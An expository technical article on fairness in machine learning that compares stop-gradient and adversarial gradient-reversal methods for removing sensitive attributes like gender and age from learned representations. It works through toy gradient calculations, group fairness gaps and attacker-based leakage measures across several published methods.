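# Stop-gradient versus adversarial training for removing sensitive attributes from learned representations

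## Sensitive attributes in learned representations and how they are measured

Neural networks that classify faces, biographies or medical scans often encode the person's sex, age or race, even when the task does not require it. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example using CelebA, a public collection of roughly 200,000 celebrity portraits labelled for features such as expression, hair and perceived gender. The researchers used a large pretrained image network to compute a set of numbers from each photograph, then trained a small classifier on those numbers to detect smiling. It was correct 90.2% of the time. A second classifier, trained on the same numbers to predict gender, was correct 98.8% of the time.

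Sensitive attributes are properties such as sex, age and race on which predictions should not depend. Two of the proposed methods for removing this dependence change the training signal. Adversarial training pushes a network to make the attribute unrecoverable from its internal representations. The stop-gradient method gives the attribute its own part of the network and blocks the main task's training signal from reaching that part. Judging either method requires knowing how a network learns, what can be recovered from its internal representations, and how its predictions treat different groups.

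### How training reaches the encoder

An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a vector of numbers (768 in the image network above) called the representation, or embedding. A head is a small network that reads the representation and predicts one label from it. By convention, Y is the task label the model is meant to predict, Ŷ is its prediction, and S is the sensitive attribute.

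The encoder and the head both have parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine their output. A loss measures how wrong the predictions are. The gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if each parameter were increased slightly on its own. Training adjusts every parameter by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the loss, first through the head and then through the encoder.

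A toy network with one parameter in each part illustrates this. The encoder multiplies the input x by w to give the representation z, the head multiplies z by v to give the prediction, and the loss is the squared error. If x = 2, w = 0.5, v = 3 and the correct answer is 1, then z is 1, the prediction is 3 and the loss is 4.

In the backward pass, the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction is twice the error, or 4. The gradient for v is therefore 4 × z = 4, and the gradient for the representation is 4 × v = 12. Multiplying 12 by x gives the gradient for w, which is 24. A step of one hundredth of the gradient takes v to 2.96 and w to 0.26, and the loss drops from 4 to about 0.29. The encoder's entire training signal from the task comes through the representation's gradient of 12, which a stop-gradient sets to zero and a gradient reversal layer multiplies by a negative constant.

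This procedure does not distinguish legitimate cues from sensitive ones. If gender helps to lower the loss, the gradient will move the encoder towards encoding gender. An encoder can also encode the attribute without pressure from the task at hand, as in the work of Tang and colleagues, who kept their pretrained encoder frozen. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) reports the same pattern in brain-scan embeddings from five pretrained models, none of them trained to identify sex. A simple classifier recovered sex from these embeddings with an accuracy, averaged over the two sexes, of between 68% and 95%.

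### Why deleting the attribute fails

A model that isn't given a sensitive attribute may still be able to work it out from other features, known as redundant encodings. For this reason, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject withholding the attribute, an approach they call "fairness through unawareness". In loan applications, for example, a postcode can stand in for race where neighbourhoods are segregated, as Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019) note in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*.

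A sensitive attribute can be inferred from many features that are each only weakly correlated with it. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit is weak evidence, but a browsing history contains many similar hints. Suppose a feature is normally distributed in each of two equally large groups, and the group means are a fifth of a standard deviation apart. Predicting the group from that feature alone is right 54% of the time. With a hundred independent features of this kind, accuracy rises to 84%, and with four hundred it reaches 98%.

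De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) introduced a dataset in *Bias in Bios*, now usually called BIOS, of 397,340 English-language online biographies, each with one of 28 occupations as the label to predict. They deleted first names and words such as "she", "his" and "mr", then trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. The sample had equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, so occupation did not reveal gender and random guessing would be 50% accurate. A word-count model reached 65.5% accuracy and a recurrent neural network reached 68.2%. The words with the most weight in the network's predictions included "women", "husband" and "mother".

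The deletion reduced the differences in how often the classifier correctly identified men's and women's occupations, with almost no loss of accuracy, but the differences remained large for some occupations. A similar deletion is impossible with photographs, because no particular pixel holds the person's gender.

### Two aims, and three gaps between groups

People who want to remove a sensitive attribute S may have either of two goals. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes fair allocation, where a model's decisions distribute some benefit evenly across groups, from invariant representations, where the representation itself does not reveal S. An employer screening applications with one model may care only about allocation. Invariance matters when the representation is passed on to others. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*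 (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical data owner who sells representations to outside firms, some indifferent to fairness and some intent on discriminating, and who cannot inspect what those firms build. Experiments are needed to determine whether pursuing one goal also achieves the other in practice.

Researchers commonly use three gaps to compare predictions between groups. In the formulas, P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) is the share of group 0 that receives a positive prediction, and further conditions after the bar narrow the group.

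Demographic parity gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)|

Equal opportunity gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 1)|

Equalized odds gap = ½ × (equal opportunity gap + |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = 1)|)

The equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in true-positive rate, the share of real positives that the model labels positive. The equalized odds gap is the average of that difference and the difference in false-positive rate, the share of real negatives that the model labels positive. Here are invented counts for a smile detector.

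| Group | Smiling | Smiling and detected | Not smiling | Not smiling but flagged | Total flagged as smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women | 60 | 54 | 40 | 4 | 58 |
| 100 men | 40 | 32 | 60 | 3 | 35 |

The detector flags 58% of the women and 35% of the men, a demographic parity gap of 23 percentage points. Its true-positive rates are 54/60 = 90% and 32/40 = 80%, so the equal opportunity gap is 10 points. The false-positive rates are 4/40 = 10% and 3/60 = 5%. Averaging the differences of 10 and 5 gives an equalized odds gap of 7.5 points. Madras and colleagues add the differences instead and would report 15 points, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

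A perfect detector would still have a demographic parity gap of 20 points on these people, because more of the women are smiling. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for this reason. They add that it would let a firm choose carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from the other, as long as the acceptance rates matched. Their own criteria, equalized odds and equal opportunity, always allow a perfect predictor.

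De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a word-count classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons in BIOS when names and pronouns were left in. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those the classifier got right, so a recruiter relying on it would have seen a pool even more male than the profession. A model that gives everyone the same answer scores zero on all three gaps, so a gap means little unless the model's accuracy is reported with it.

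### Reading an attacker's score

Researchers measure leakage by training an attacker, a new classifier that tries to predict S from the representation after the encoder has been trained and frozen. They compare its accuracy on new examples with a baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the larger group. In CelebA, the larger gender group makes up 57% of the images, so an attacker accuracy of 98.8% on gender is a very large leak. The larger age group makes up 77%. In UTKFace, a set of about 20,000 face photographs with age and gender labels, the larger age group makes up 64% when researchers divide people at age 35. An attacker accuracy of 70% therefore indicates leakage for CelebA gender but is below the baseline for CelebA age.

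Balanced accuracy avoids the problem by computing accuracy within each group and averaging the results. With two groups, a constant guess is right about everyone in one and nobody in the other, so it scores 50% regardless of group sizes. *TEMPER* (2026), a work on face recognition, notes that the figure is 25% with four ethnic groups. In one test on CelebA age, Tang and colleagues masked an embedding with random noise, and their attacker still reached 63.1% accuracy. Its balanced accuracy was only 50.1%, which means it recovered essentially no information about age.

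A low score can also mean that the attacker was weak, so researchers usually train several kinds. *FairSplit* (2026) uses a linear classifier and a small neural network. On one set of image features, the linear classifier scored only 50–64% on the part of the embedding meant to be free of S, while the neural network recovered the attribute in every setting. The attackers in *TEMPER* share no parameters, data order or optimiser with the classifiers used in training, so a method cannot score well merely by having learned to defeat those particular classifiers. Even so, an attacker's score is only a lower limit on what somebody else might recover.

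### What independence guarantees

If the representation contains no information about S at all, demographic parity follows, and the proof is short. Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of the representation Z in the two groups. The total variation distance (TV) between them is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any set A of possible representations:

TV = max over all A of |P₀(A) − P₁(A)|

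The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Any head that sees only Z divides the possible representations into those it labels positive and those it labels negative. Let A⁺ be the positive set. The share of group 0 with a positive prediction is then P₀(A⁺), the share of group 1 is P₁(A⁺), and

demographic parity gap = |P₀(A⁺) − P₁(A⁺)| ≤ TV.

When Z is independent of S, P₀ equals P₁, so the distance and the gap are both zero. This holds for every head later trained on Z, which makes the result attractive to the data owner that Madras and colleagues imagine.

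The same total variation (TV) distance limits how accurately an attacker can predict the group. An attacker that guesses group 0 on a set A and group 1 elsewhere has a balanced accuracy of ½ × (1 + P₀(A) − P₁(A)), so the best possible attacker scores ½ × (1 + TV). *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) contains a theorem relating the two quantities in terms of the attacker's error. Because TV also bounds the demographic parity gap of any head, no head can have a gap above 10 percentage points if the best possible attacker has a balanced accuracy of 55%. A trained attacker may score lower than the best possible one, and its score then doesn't guarantee any limit on the gap.

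When a head has a demographic parity gap, its predictions can be used to guess the sensitive attribute better than chance. Guessing "woman" whenever the detector in the table reports a smile, and "man" otherwise, is correct for 58 women and 65 men. That is an accuracy of 61.5%, or ½ × (1 + 0.23), where 0.23 is the gap.

Independence of Z and S does not guarantee equalized odds. Suppose the representation is a single bit that equals 1 for 50 of the 60 smiling women, all 40 smiling men and 10 of the men who are not smiling. The bit is 1 for 50 of the 100 women and 50 of the 100 men, so it reveals nothing about gender. But a head that outputs the bit as its prediction correctly classifies 83% of smiling women and 100% of smiling men. To guarantee equalized odds, Z and S must be independent among people with the same Y, so Madras and colleagues also give their adversary the task label when equalized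 odds is the goal.

Conversely, a demographic parity gap of zero does not show that the representation is free of S. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a constant predictor satisfies demographic parity, and this holds for any representation. A useful predictor's outputs can also be unaffected by an attribute in its representation. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) takes a trained CelebA smile detector with a 512-number representation, appends another attribute as an extra number, and extends the head so that it ignores the addition. Every prediction stays the same, but an attacker can now read the attribute directly from the representation.

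Tang and colleagues' smile detector comes close to this. They trained it with a penalty on the demographic parity gap, but the encoder was frozen, so the penalty could change only the head. Its predictions had an equal opportunity gap of 1.5 points, an equalized odds gap of 2.3 and a demographic parity gap of 10.5. The attacker predicted gender almost without error from the same representation.

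## What blocking or reversing a gradient does to an encoder

That smile detector's encoder was frozen. When an encoder is trained, each head attached to it passes back a gradient, and a designer can change that gradient before it reaches the encoder without changing the head's input. Designers can place stop-gradients and gradient reversal layers at several points in a network, and their effect on the sensitive attribute S depends heavily on the placement.

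### The forward and backward rules

Every operation in a network has a forward rule, which turns its input into its output, and a backward rule, which turns the gradient g arriving from later operations into a gradient for earlier ones. The backward rule normally follows from the forward rule by calculus, so an operation that multiplies its input by 3 also multiplies the gradient by 3. Stop-gradient and gradient reversal pass their input forward unchanged but replace the usual backward rule with a different one.

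```
stop_gradient(z)
    forward:      return z
    backward(g):  return 0

reverse_gradient(z, λ)
    forward:      return z
    backward(g):  return −λ × g
```

In JAX, a software library that computes gradients automatically, stop-gradient returns its input unchanged, but differentiation treats the result as a constant. The JAX documentation gives the example of squaring the number 3. Applying stop-gradient to the 3 leaves the value at 9 but changes the gradient from 6 to 0. Programmers also call this detaching a value.

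A stop-gradient blocks the gradient along one path through the computation, but the same variable can still receive a gradient through another. For example, at x = 3, x × stop_gradient(x) has a value of 9 and a gradient of 3, because only the first factor is differentiated.

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* to train a classifier that would work on images from two sources when only one source had labels. They added a head that predicted which source an image came from and reversed the gradient passing from that head to the encoder, so that the encoder would learn features that were similar across the two sources. They call the layer a "pseudo-function" because no real function has both its forward and its backward rule. In *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination*, Raff and Sylvester (2018) used the same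 method with a sensitive attribute in place of the image source.

One training step then looks like this, where `op` is stop_gradient, reverse_gradient or nothing at all.

```
z = encoder(x)
task_loss      = loss(task_head(z), y)
sensitive_loss = loss(sensitive_head(op(z)), s)
minimise task_loss + sensitive_loss
```

### One encoder with two heads

A network small enough to work by hand shows the difference. The encoder multiplies the input x by w to give z. Each of two heads multiplies z by its own weight to give a logit a. The logistic function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^−a) converts each logit into a predicted probability that the label is 1. The logistic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and its gradient with respect to the logit is the predicted probability minus the label.

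Let x = 1, w = 2 and both head weights equal 1. Then z and both logits are 2, and both heads give label 1 a probability of 0.881. Suppose the correct labels are y = 0 and s = 1. The task head is badly wrong and sends a gradient of 0.881 − 0 = 0.881 to z. The sensitive head is nearly right and sends 0.881 − 1 = −0.119. Since x = 1, the gradient on w is the sum of the gradients that reach z.

| Before the sensitive head | From the task head | From the sensitive head | Gradient on w | w after a step of one tenth |
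|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.881 | −0.119 | 0.762 | 1.924 |
| Stop-gradient | 0.881 | 0 | 0.881 | 1.912 |
| Reversal, λ = 1 | 0.881 | +0.119 | 1.000 | 1.900 |

Training subtracts the gradient, so all three versions shrink w, which lowers the task loss. A larger w would lower the sensitive loss, so an ordinary sensitive head slows the shrinking a little, while gradient reversal speeds it up.

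The sensitive head's own weight has a gradient of −0.119 × 2 = −0.238 in every row, because the operation sits between the head and the encoder and changes only the gradient passed back to the encoder. The head therefore keeps learning to predict S in all three versions. Reversal makes the head an adversary, since the reversed gradient pushes the encoder to increase the head's loss at every step. With a stop-gradient, the head is a passive probe that shows how well a classifier can read S from z, much as an attacker does after training. The encoder learns exactly what it would have learned without the head, so a stop-gradient in this position does not remove any information about S from z.

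A reversal layer with λ = 0 is a stop-gradient. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an adversary to predict the race, gender or age of people who wrote tweets. They blocked its gradient from reaching the encoder for the first several passes through the data, then let the reversed gradient through. This schedule gave no improvement over their other settings.

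Reversal can harm the task when the two labels agree, which the toy example doesn't show because its labels differ. If y and s are both 0, each head returns a gradient of 0.881. With λ = 1, reversal gives 0.881 − 0.881 = 0, so the encoder learns nothing from this example. With λ = 2, the gradient is −0.881, so w grows even though that makes the task prediction worse. When S and the task label tend to coincide, reversal removes some of the information the task head needs.

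### A separate branch behind a stop-gradient

Designs that rely on a stop-gradient instead place it between a branch reserved for S and the task head. Suppose the encoder has two branches, with weights 1 and 2, so that an input of x = 1 gives a task embedding e_t = 1 and a sensitive embedding e_s = 2. The sensitive head's logit is e_s, and the task head's logit is e_t + 0.5 × e_s. Both logits are again 2, and the labels are still y = 0 and s = 1.

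| Gradient on | No block | Stop-gradient between e_s and the task head |
|---|---|---|
| Task branch weight | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Sensitive branch weight | +0.321 | −0.119 |
| Task head's weight for e_s | 1.762 | 1.762 |

Without the block, the sensitive branch receives a gradient of 0.881 × 0.5 = 0.440 from the task loss and −0.119 from the sensitive loss, for a total of +0.321. The next step therefore shrinks e_s and makes the sensitive head less accurate on this example. With the block, only the −0.119 remains, so e_s grows and the branch stays predictive of S.

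The task loss can also strengthen the branch's signal for S instead of eroding it. If the task head's weight for e_s were −0.5, the task logit would be 0 and the task loss would contribute 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25, making the total without a block −0.369. An unblocked task loss moves the branch in whichever direction improves the task prediction. With a stop-gradient, only the loss on the sensitive label updates the branch, provided no other loss reaches it.

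The last row of the table matters most for fairness. The gradient on the task head's weight for e_s is 0.881 × 2 = 1.762 in both columns because it reaches that weight before it reaches the block, so the head can still learn from the sensitive embedding. Four updates with a step size of 0.1 take the weight from 0.5 to about −0.12, after which a larger e_s lowers the head's score for a positive label. On data where s = 1 usually goes with y = 0, the head would learn to predict from group membership.

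A stop-gradient leaves the forward pass unchanged, so the task head still receives the full sensitive embedding, e_s. When Tang and colleagues built up FairNVT one component at a time, adding a sensitive branch to a smile detector that already had a fairness loss raised accuracy from 91.4% to 92.2%, but it also raised the demographic parity gap from 11.1 to 14.4 points. They concluded that the branch had supplied sensitive information that helped with the task. Their full design adds random noise to the sensitive embedding before passing it to the task head, and any reduction in what that embedding reveals comes from the noise.

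*FairSplit* divides a single embedding with a mask, a vector of zeros and ones, and the classifier receives only the coordinates multiplied by one. Multiplying a coordinate by zero removes its value in the forward pass and the classifier's gradient in the backward pass. The classifier therefore cannot learn to use the coordinates set aside for the sensitive attribute S, although the coordinates it does receive may still carry some information about S.

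### Routes that stay open

A stop-gradient blocks only the path it is placed on, and designs with two branches usually have several paths. One runs through the orthogonality loss, which penalizes similarity between the task and sensitive embeddings. Tang and colleagues use the squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which depends on both and so sends a gradient to both branches. For e_t = (1, 0) and e_s = (1, 1), the squared cosine is 0.5. Its gradient is (0, 1) with respect to the task embedding and (0.5, −0.5) with respect to the sensitive embedding, so a small descent step turns the two vectors away from each other. What the task branch has learned can therefore still change the sensitive branch, whether or not the task loss's gradient is blocked.

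The orthogonality loss also includes a term that measures statistical dependence between the task embedding and the sensitive labels. This term doesn't involve e_s, so it sends no gradient to the sensitive branch.

Training the two networks in sequence can block this route. *FairREAD* (Gao, Hao and Zhou, 2024), a method for chest X-rays, first trains a separate network to predict demographic attributes, then trains the disease network with penalties that push its embedding away from the demographic one. The demographic network has finished training by then, so the penalties adjust only the disease network. When both branches train together, a further stop-gradient on e_s inside the orthogonality loss would have the same effect.

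The fairness loss may also send a gradient into the sensitive branch. In FairNVT, this loss is the difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities, computed from the task head's output. Its gradient always reaches the task head and the task branch. If the program detaches e_s before joining it to e_t, no loss computed from the fused embedding can send a gradient to the sensitive branch, including the fairness loss. To block only the task loss, the program has to run the task head twice, once with e_s detached and once without. Tang and colleagues describe blocking the gradient of the task classification loss but do not mention the fairness loss there. An unblocked fairness loss could narrow the gap between the groups by making the sensitive branch less informative, while the sensitive head trains that branch to be more informative.

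Shared layers can undo the block altogether. Suppose both branches read the output of a common first layer with weight c = 1, with everything else unchanged. The task loss's gradient is blocked at e_s but still flows back through e_t, contributing 0.881 to the gradient on c. The sensitive loss contributes −0.119 × 2 = −0.238, for a total of 0.642. With a step size of 0.1, c falls to 0.936. The sensitive branch's own weight rises from 2 to 2.012, but e_s, the product of the two weights, falls to 1.88. With fully separate branches, the same step would have raised e_s to 2.01.

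FairNVT avoids the problem because its large pretrained network stays frozen and each branch has its own small set of trainable layers, called an adapter. FairSplit instead uses one encoder to produce every coordinate and trains that encoder's layers on four objectives: the classification loss, a penalty on dependence between the fair coordinates and S, a reward for dependence between the sensitive coordinates and S, and a compression loss. The compression loss draws together the fair coordinates of examples with the same task label and the sensitive coordinates of examples from the same group. FairSplit's mask keeps the sensitive coordinates out of the classifier's input, but the classification loss can still change the layers that compute them.

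### Stop-gradients and minus signs in adversarial training

Adversarial training often includes a stop-gradient. In the second stage of FairREAD, Gao and colleagues alternate between two updates. The first trains the adversary to predict the demographic attributes from the embedding z, and the second trains the rest of the model on the task loss minus a multiple of the adversary's loss. The first update must leave the encoder unchanged, which programmers commonly ensure by detaching z. The second keeps the adversary's weights fixed, but the gradient still has to pass back through them to reach the encoder.

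In the toy example, the adversary's step raises its weight from 1 to 1.024, and the encoder's step then has a gradient of 0.998 on w, compared with 1.000 for a reversal layer. Since the two are nearly the same, a detached embedding in the code does not show that a method works without an adversary. That depends on whether another step carries the adversary's gradient back to the encoder.

A reversal layer merges the two updates into one. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) compares the procedures and describes the single-pass version. The task loss updates the task head and the encoder as usual, and the sensitive loss updates the adversary as usual. Only the gradient of the sensitive loss with respect to the encoder is multiplied by −λ.

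The merged version also changes a sign in the written objective, and this is easy to get wrong. Ganin and Lempitsky start from a contest over one quantity,

task loss − λ × adversary's loss.

The encoder and the task head minimise it. The adversary maximises it, which amounts to minimising the adversary's own loss. Ordinary training software minimises one quantity over all parameters and cannot run this contest directly. Once the reversal layer is in place, the quantity to minimise is

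task loss + adversary's loss,

with a plus sign, because the layer supplies the minus on the way back to the encoder. Elazar and Goldberg write out both forms in the same way. So do Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, who use a reversed head to suppress demographic information in a hate-speech classifier.

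If somebody subtracts the sensitive head's loss but leaves out the reversal layer and minimises over all the parameters, the encoder's gradient in the toy example is still 1.000, as with reversal, but the gradient on the head's weight changes from −0.238 to +0.238. The weight shrinks and eventually turns negative. At −1 the head gives the correct group a probability of only 12%, although z still equals 2 and reveals S as clearly as before. Raff and Sylvester warn that such a network can "throw the game" by becoming very good at recognising the attribute and then reversing the correct prediction in its next-to-last layer. With the head's weight at −1, the subtracted loss also contributes −0.881 to the gradient on w, which makes w larger and the attribute easier to read.

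*FairDisCo* (Du, Hers and colleagues, 2022), a method for diagnosing skin conditions, addresses a similar problem without a reversal layer. Its encoder minimises a confusion loss, which is lowest when the sensitive head gives every skin type the same probability. The head could do this by setting its own weights to zero, which would leave all the information about skin type in the representation. *FairDisCo* therefore adds an ordinary prediction loss that adjusts only the head, which has the same effect as a stop-gradient between that loss and the encoder. The prediction loss keeps training the head to identify skin type, while the confusion loss changes the representation.

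The confusion loss and gradient reversal differ in the strength of the gradient they pass back. With two groups, the gradient of the confusion loss on the sensitive logit is the predicted probability minus one half. For an example with s = 1, this is 0.381 at a logit of 2, compared with 0.119 from reversal, and 0.482 at a logit of 4, compared with 0.018. Reversal therefore passes back the least on examples where the head is most confidently right, which are those where S is easiest to read. The confusion loss also pulls the prediction back if it overshoots 50%, whereas reversal keeps pushing it in the same direction.

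Published values of λ are not always directly comparable, because papers apply it in different places. Ganin and Lempitsky put it inside the reversal layer, where it scales only the gradient passed to the encoder. Raff and Sylvester multiply the whole sensitive loss by λ and then reverse the gradient with a factor of −1, so λ also scales the gradient on the head's weights. They set λ to 100 and report similar performance for values from 50 to 2,000. Elazar and Goldberg put λ inside the reversal layer and tried values from 0.5 to 5.

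### Stride-Net's two sensitive heads

Rashid, Imam and colleagues (2026), in *Stride-Net*, attach an ordinary sensitive head and a reversed one to the same representation. Their model decides whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, and the sensitive attributes are race and the combination of race and gender. It cuts each image into patches, and a learned mask selects the patches that best match text embeddings of the disease labels. The embeddings of the selected patches form the representation Z. A disease head reads Z, and so do two classifiers that predict S, one of them trained with gradient reversal. The printed objective is

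L_total = L_c + αL_GOT + βL_s − γL_conf.

L_c is the disease loss, and L_GOT rewards agreement between the patches and the label text. L_s and L_conf are the prediction losses of the ordinary and reversed sensitive heads, and the Greek letters are weights. The formula doesn't block the ordinary head's gradient from reaching the encoder, so L_s pushes the encoder to make S easier to predict.

The minus sign before L_conf is the same as in the two-player contest, but according to the text, the head also uses gradient reversal. If both are taken literally, the two sign changes cancel. The toy example shows what each combination would do at the first step, with all head weights at 1, β = γ = λ = 1 and L_GOT omitted.

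| How the reversed head's loss enters | That head learns to | Gradient on w | Gradient on w with a stop-gradient before the ordinary head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal layer, plus sign | predict S | 0.881 | 1.000 |
| No reversal layer, minus sign | mispredict S | 0.881 | 1.000 |
| Reversal layer and minus sign | mispredict S | 0.642 | 0.762 |

Under the literal reading (bottom row), the encoder at first receives the same signal as it would from two ordinary sensitive heads, while the "reversed" head trains to be wrong. Rashid and colleagues probably did not run this. A prediction loss has no upper limit, so a head that maximises it can keep lowering the total by becoming more and more confidently wrong, and training would probably break down. The same objection applies to a minus sign with no reversal layer. Most likely, the minus sign is shorthand for the contest between encoder and head,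 and the code reverses the gradient once.

Even then, the two sensitive heads push the encoder in opposite directions. Both learn to predict the same labels from the same representation, so their gradients will tend to be similar, but the encoder receives one with weight β and the other with weight −γ. If the heads were identical, they would act on the encoder as a single reversed head of strength γ − β. With equal weights, their gradients would cancel, and the encoder's gradient would be 0.881, the same as when the only sensitive head is behind a stop-gradient. With γ = 2 and β = 1, it would be 1.000, the same as plain reversal at λ = 1. If β were larger than γ, the encoder would learn to keep S. Real heads start from different random weights, so their gradients would cancel only partially. Rashid and colleagues recommend a weight of 2 for the confusion loss but give no value for β.

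A stop-gradient before the ordinary head would keep that head's loss from updating the encoder. The head would become a probe, and the reversed head would act on the encoder at full strength. *FairDisCo* explicitly states that the ordinary loss optimises only the sensitive head. The *Stride-Net* paper mentions no detach or stop-gradient and describes all its components as trained jointly, end to end. *The Good, the Better, and the Best* (2026), on face recognition, also mixes ordinary and reversed heads on one embedding, but it assigns each group of attributes to either prediction or suppression, so no attribute pulls the encoder both ways.

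Rashid and colleagues report accuracy and fairness but no attacker's score, so their results don't show how much of S remains in Z or which version they trained. On MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, the lowest true-positive rate among racial groups was 78% of the highest, averaged over classes, in a model with only the text-matching loss, and 87% in the full model. But the full model added both the patch mask and adversarial training, and either could have produced this fairness gain.

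## The case for an adversary

The reversed head in *Stride-Net* reflects a widely held view that a representation keeps a sensitive attribute S unless something in training removes it. On this view, training should use a learned adversary to remove S, because a fixed penalty responds only to the kinds of trace it was built to measure. The main objection is that training two opposed networks may never converge, and several later methods try to fix that.

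### What an opponent can find

*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) describes the adversary as an "adaptive measure of dependence" between the representation and the sensitive attribute S. The adversary keeps training as the encoder changes, so it can detect whatever dependence remains.

Suppose a representation is a single number that is always 0 for one group and equally often −1 and +1 for the other. Both groups average 0, so a penalty on the difference in means is zero, even though the number reveals the sensitive attribute S exactly. A small neural network used as the adversary would soon learn the pattern, and its reversed gradient would push the encoder to remove it. A linear adversary would miss it, as the penalty does.

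A better fixed penalty, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares whole distributions. With a suitable measure of similarity, it is zero only when the two groups' distributions are identical, but when it is merely small, an attacker may still be able to predict the sensitive attribute. Madras and colleagues trained encoders on insurance and medical records, then had attackers predict whether each patient was over 70. Always guessing the larger group would be right about 74% of the time. Two of the encoders had MMDs of 0.0011 and 0.000034, a thirtyfold difference, but attackers were right 78.6% and 78.7% of the time. An encoder trained against an adversary that read its representation had an MMD of 0.000027, close to the lower of those two, but the attacker was right only 76.1% of the time.

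None of these encoders was trained to minimise MMD, so the comparison shows only that MMD is an unreliable measure of leakage. Edwards and Storkey did not settle when an adversary is better than an MMD penalty.

### From domain adaptation to fairness

Edwards and Storkey trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 trained each part of a representation to be unpredictable from the others. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues popularized adversaries with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

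Ganin and Lempitsky introduced adversarial training to domain adaptation in the same year and gave a theoretical reason for it. A classifier's error on a new source of images is at most its error on the old source, plus a term for how far apart the two sources' representations are, plus a constant. How well a head can predict the source gives an estimate of that distance, so training the encoder against the head should shrink the distance. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the method more fully.

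Inspired by this work, Edwards and Storkey replaced the image source with S. They tested this on hospital records and on Adult, a set of about 45,000 US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They updated the encoder and the adversary in turn. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) also used Adult, with gender as S, but trained with a gradient reversal layer. Because labels for sensitive attributes are often hard to get, they tested how many gender labels the adversary needs. In most cases, 500 examples, or 1.5% of the training data, significantly affected the gaps between men and women.

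### The minimax objective and one training step

Edwards and Storkey combine three terms:

L = α × reconstruction error + β × D + γ × task loss.

The reconstruction error measures how well another network, the decoder, can rebuild the input from the representation. D is the average logarithm of the probability that the adversary gives to the correct group, which is minus its usual prediction loss. With θ for the parameters of the encoder, decoder and task head, and φ for those of the adversary, the objective is

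min over θ, max over φ, of L(θ, φ).

With α = 0 and γ = 1, this is Ganin and Lempitsky's adversarial objective with β in place of λ. The terms other than D are essential, because an encoder trained on D alone could give everyone the same representation.

*Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) proves that for a fixed encoder, the best adversary outputs the true probability of each group given the representation. D then equals minus the entropy of S given the representation, which is the uncertainty about S that remains once the representation is known. An encoder that lowers D against this adversary raises that uncertainty, which is greatest when the representation is independent of S. For two equally large groups, D is log ½ ≈ −0.693 when the representation is independent of S and can reach 0 when it reveals S completely.

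Fully training the adversary after every change to the encoder would take too long, so Edwards and Storkey update the adversary and the rest of the model on alternate small batches of examples. For each batch, the program computes the representations, the predictions and L, then moves either the adversary's parameters up the gradient of L or all the other parameters down it.

A toy game with no task loss shows what the two updates do. The representation is a single number, equal to x for everyone in group 1 and −x for everyone in group 0. The encoder controls x, and the adversary multiplies the representation by its weight y to get a logit. Both x and y start at 1, so the adversary gives the correct group a probability of 73% and D is −0.3133.

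1. The adversary's gradient is 0.269. A step of size 0.1 raises y to 1.027, and D rises to −0.3061.
2. The encoder's gradient is now 0.271. A step of the same size lowers x to 0.973, and D falls to −0.3135.

The groups have moved closer together, but D has almost returned to its starting value because the adversary has become more sensitive to the distance between them.

The adversary and the encoder are hard to keep in balance. Edwards and Storkey warn that a very good adversary passes back only weak gradients, while a poor one passes back uninformative ones. They sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and pausing the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%.

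### Matching the adversary to a fairness criterion

An adversary that has to predict S for everyone pushes the encoder towards demographic parity. Beutel and colleagues changed this fairness goal by changing the adversary's training data. If the adversary trains only on high earners, the encoder has to hide gender only among high earners, which corresponds to equal opportunity. In their experiments, training the adversary on one income group did the most to narrow the gap between men and women in that group.

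Madras and colleagues built the criterion into the adversary's loss, in a method they call LAFTR (Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations). The adversary outputs a guess h between 0 and 1. For demographic parity, it maximises

V = (average h in group 1) − (average h in group 0).

The largest possible V is the total variation distance between the groups' representations. No head can have a larger demographic parity gap than this, because an adversary can match any head's gap by copying its predictions or reversing them. For the smile detector that flagged 58% of women and 35% of men, copying gives V = 0.23.

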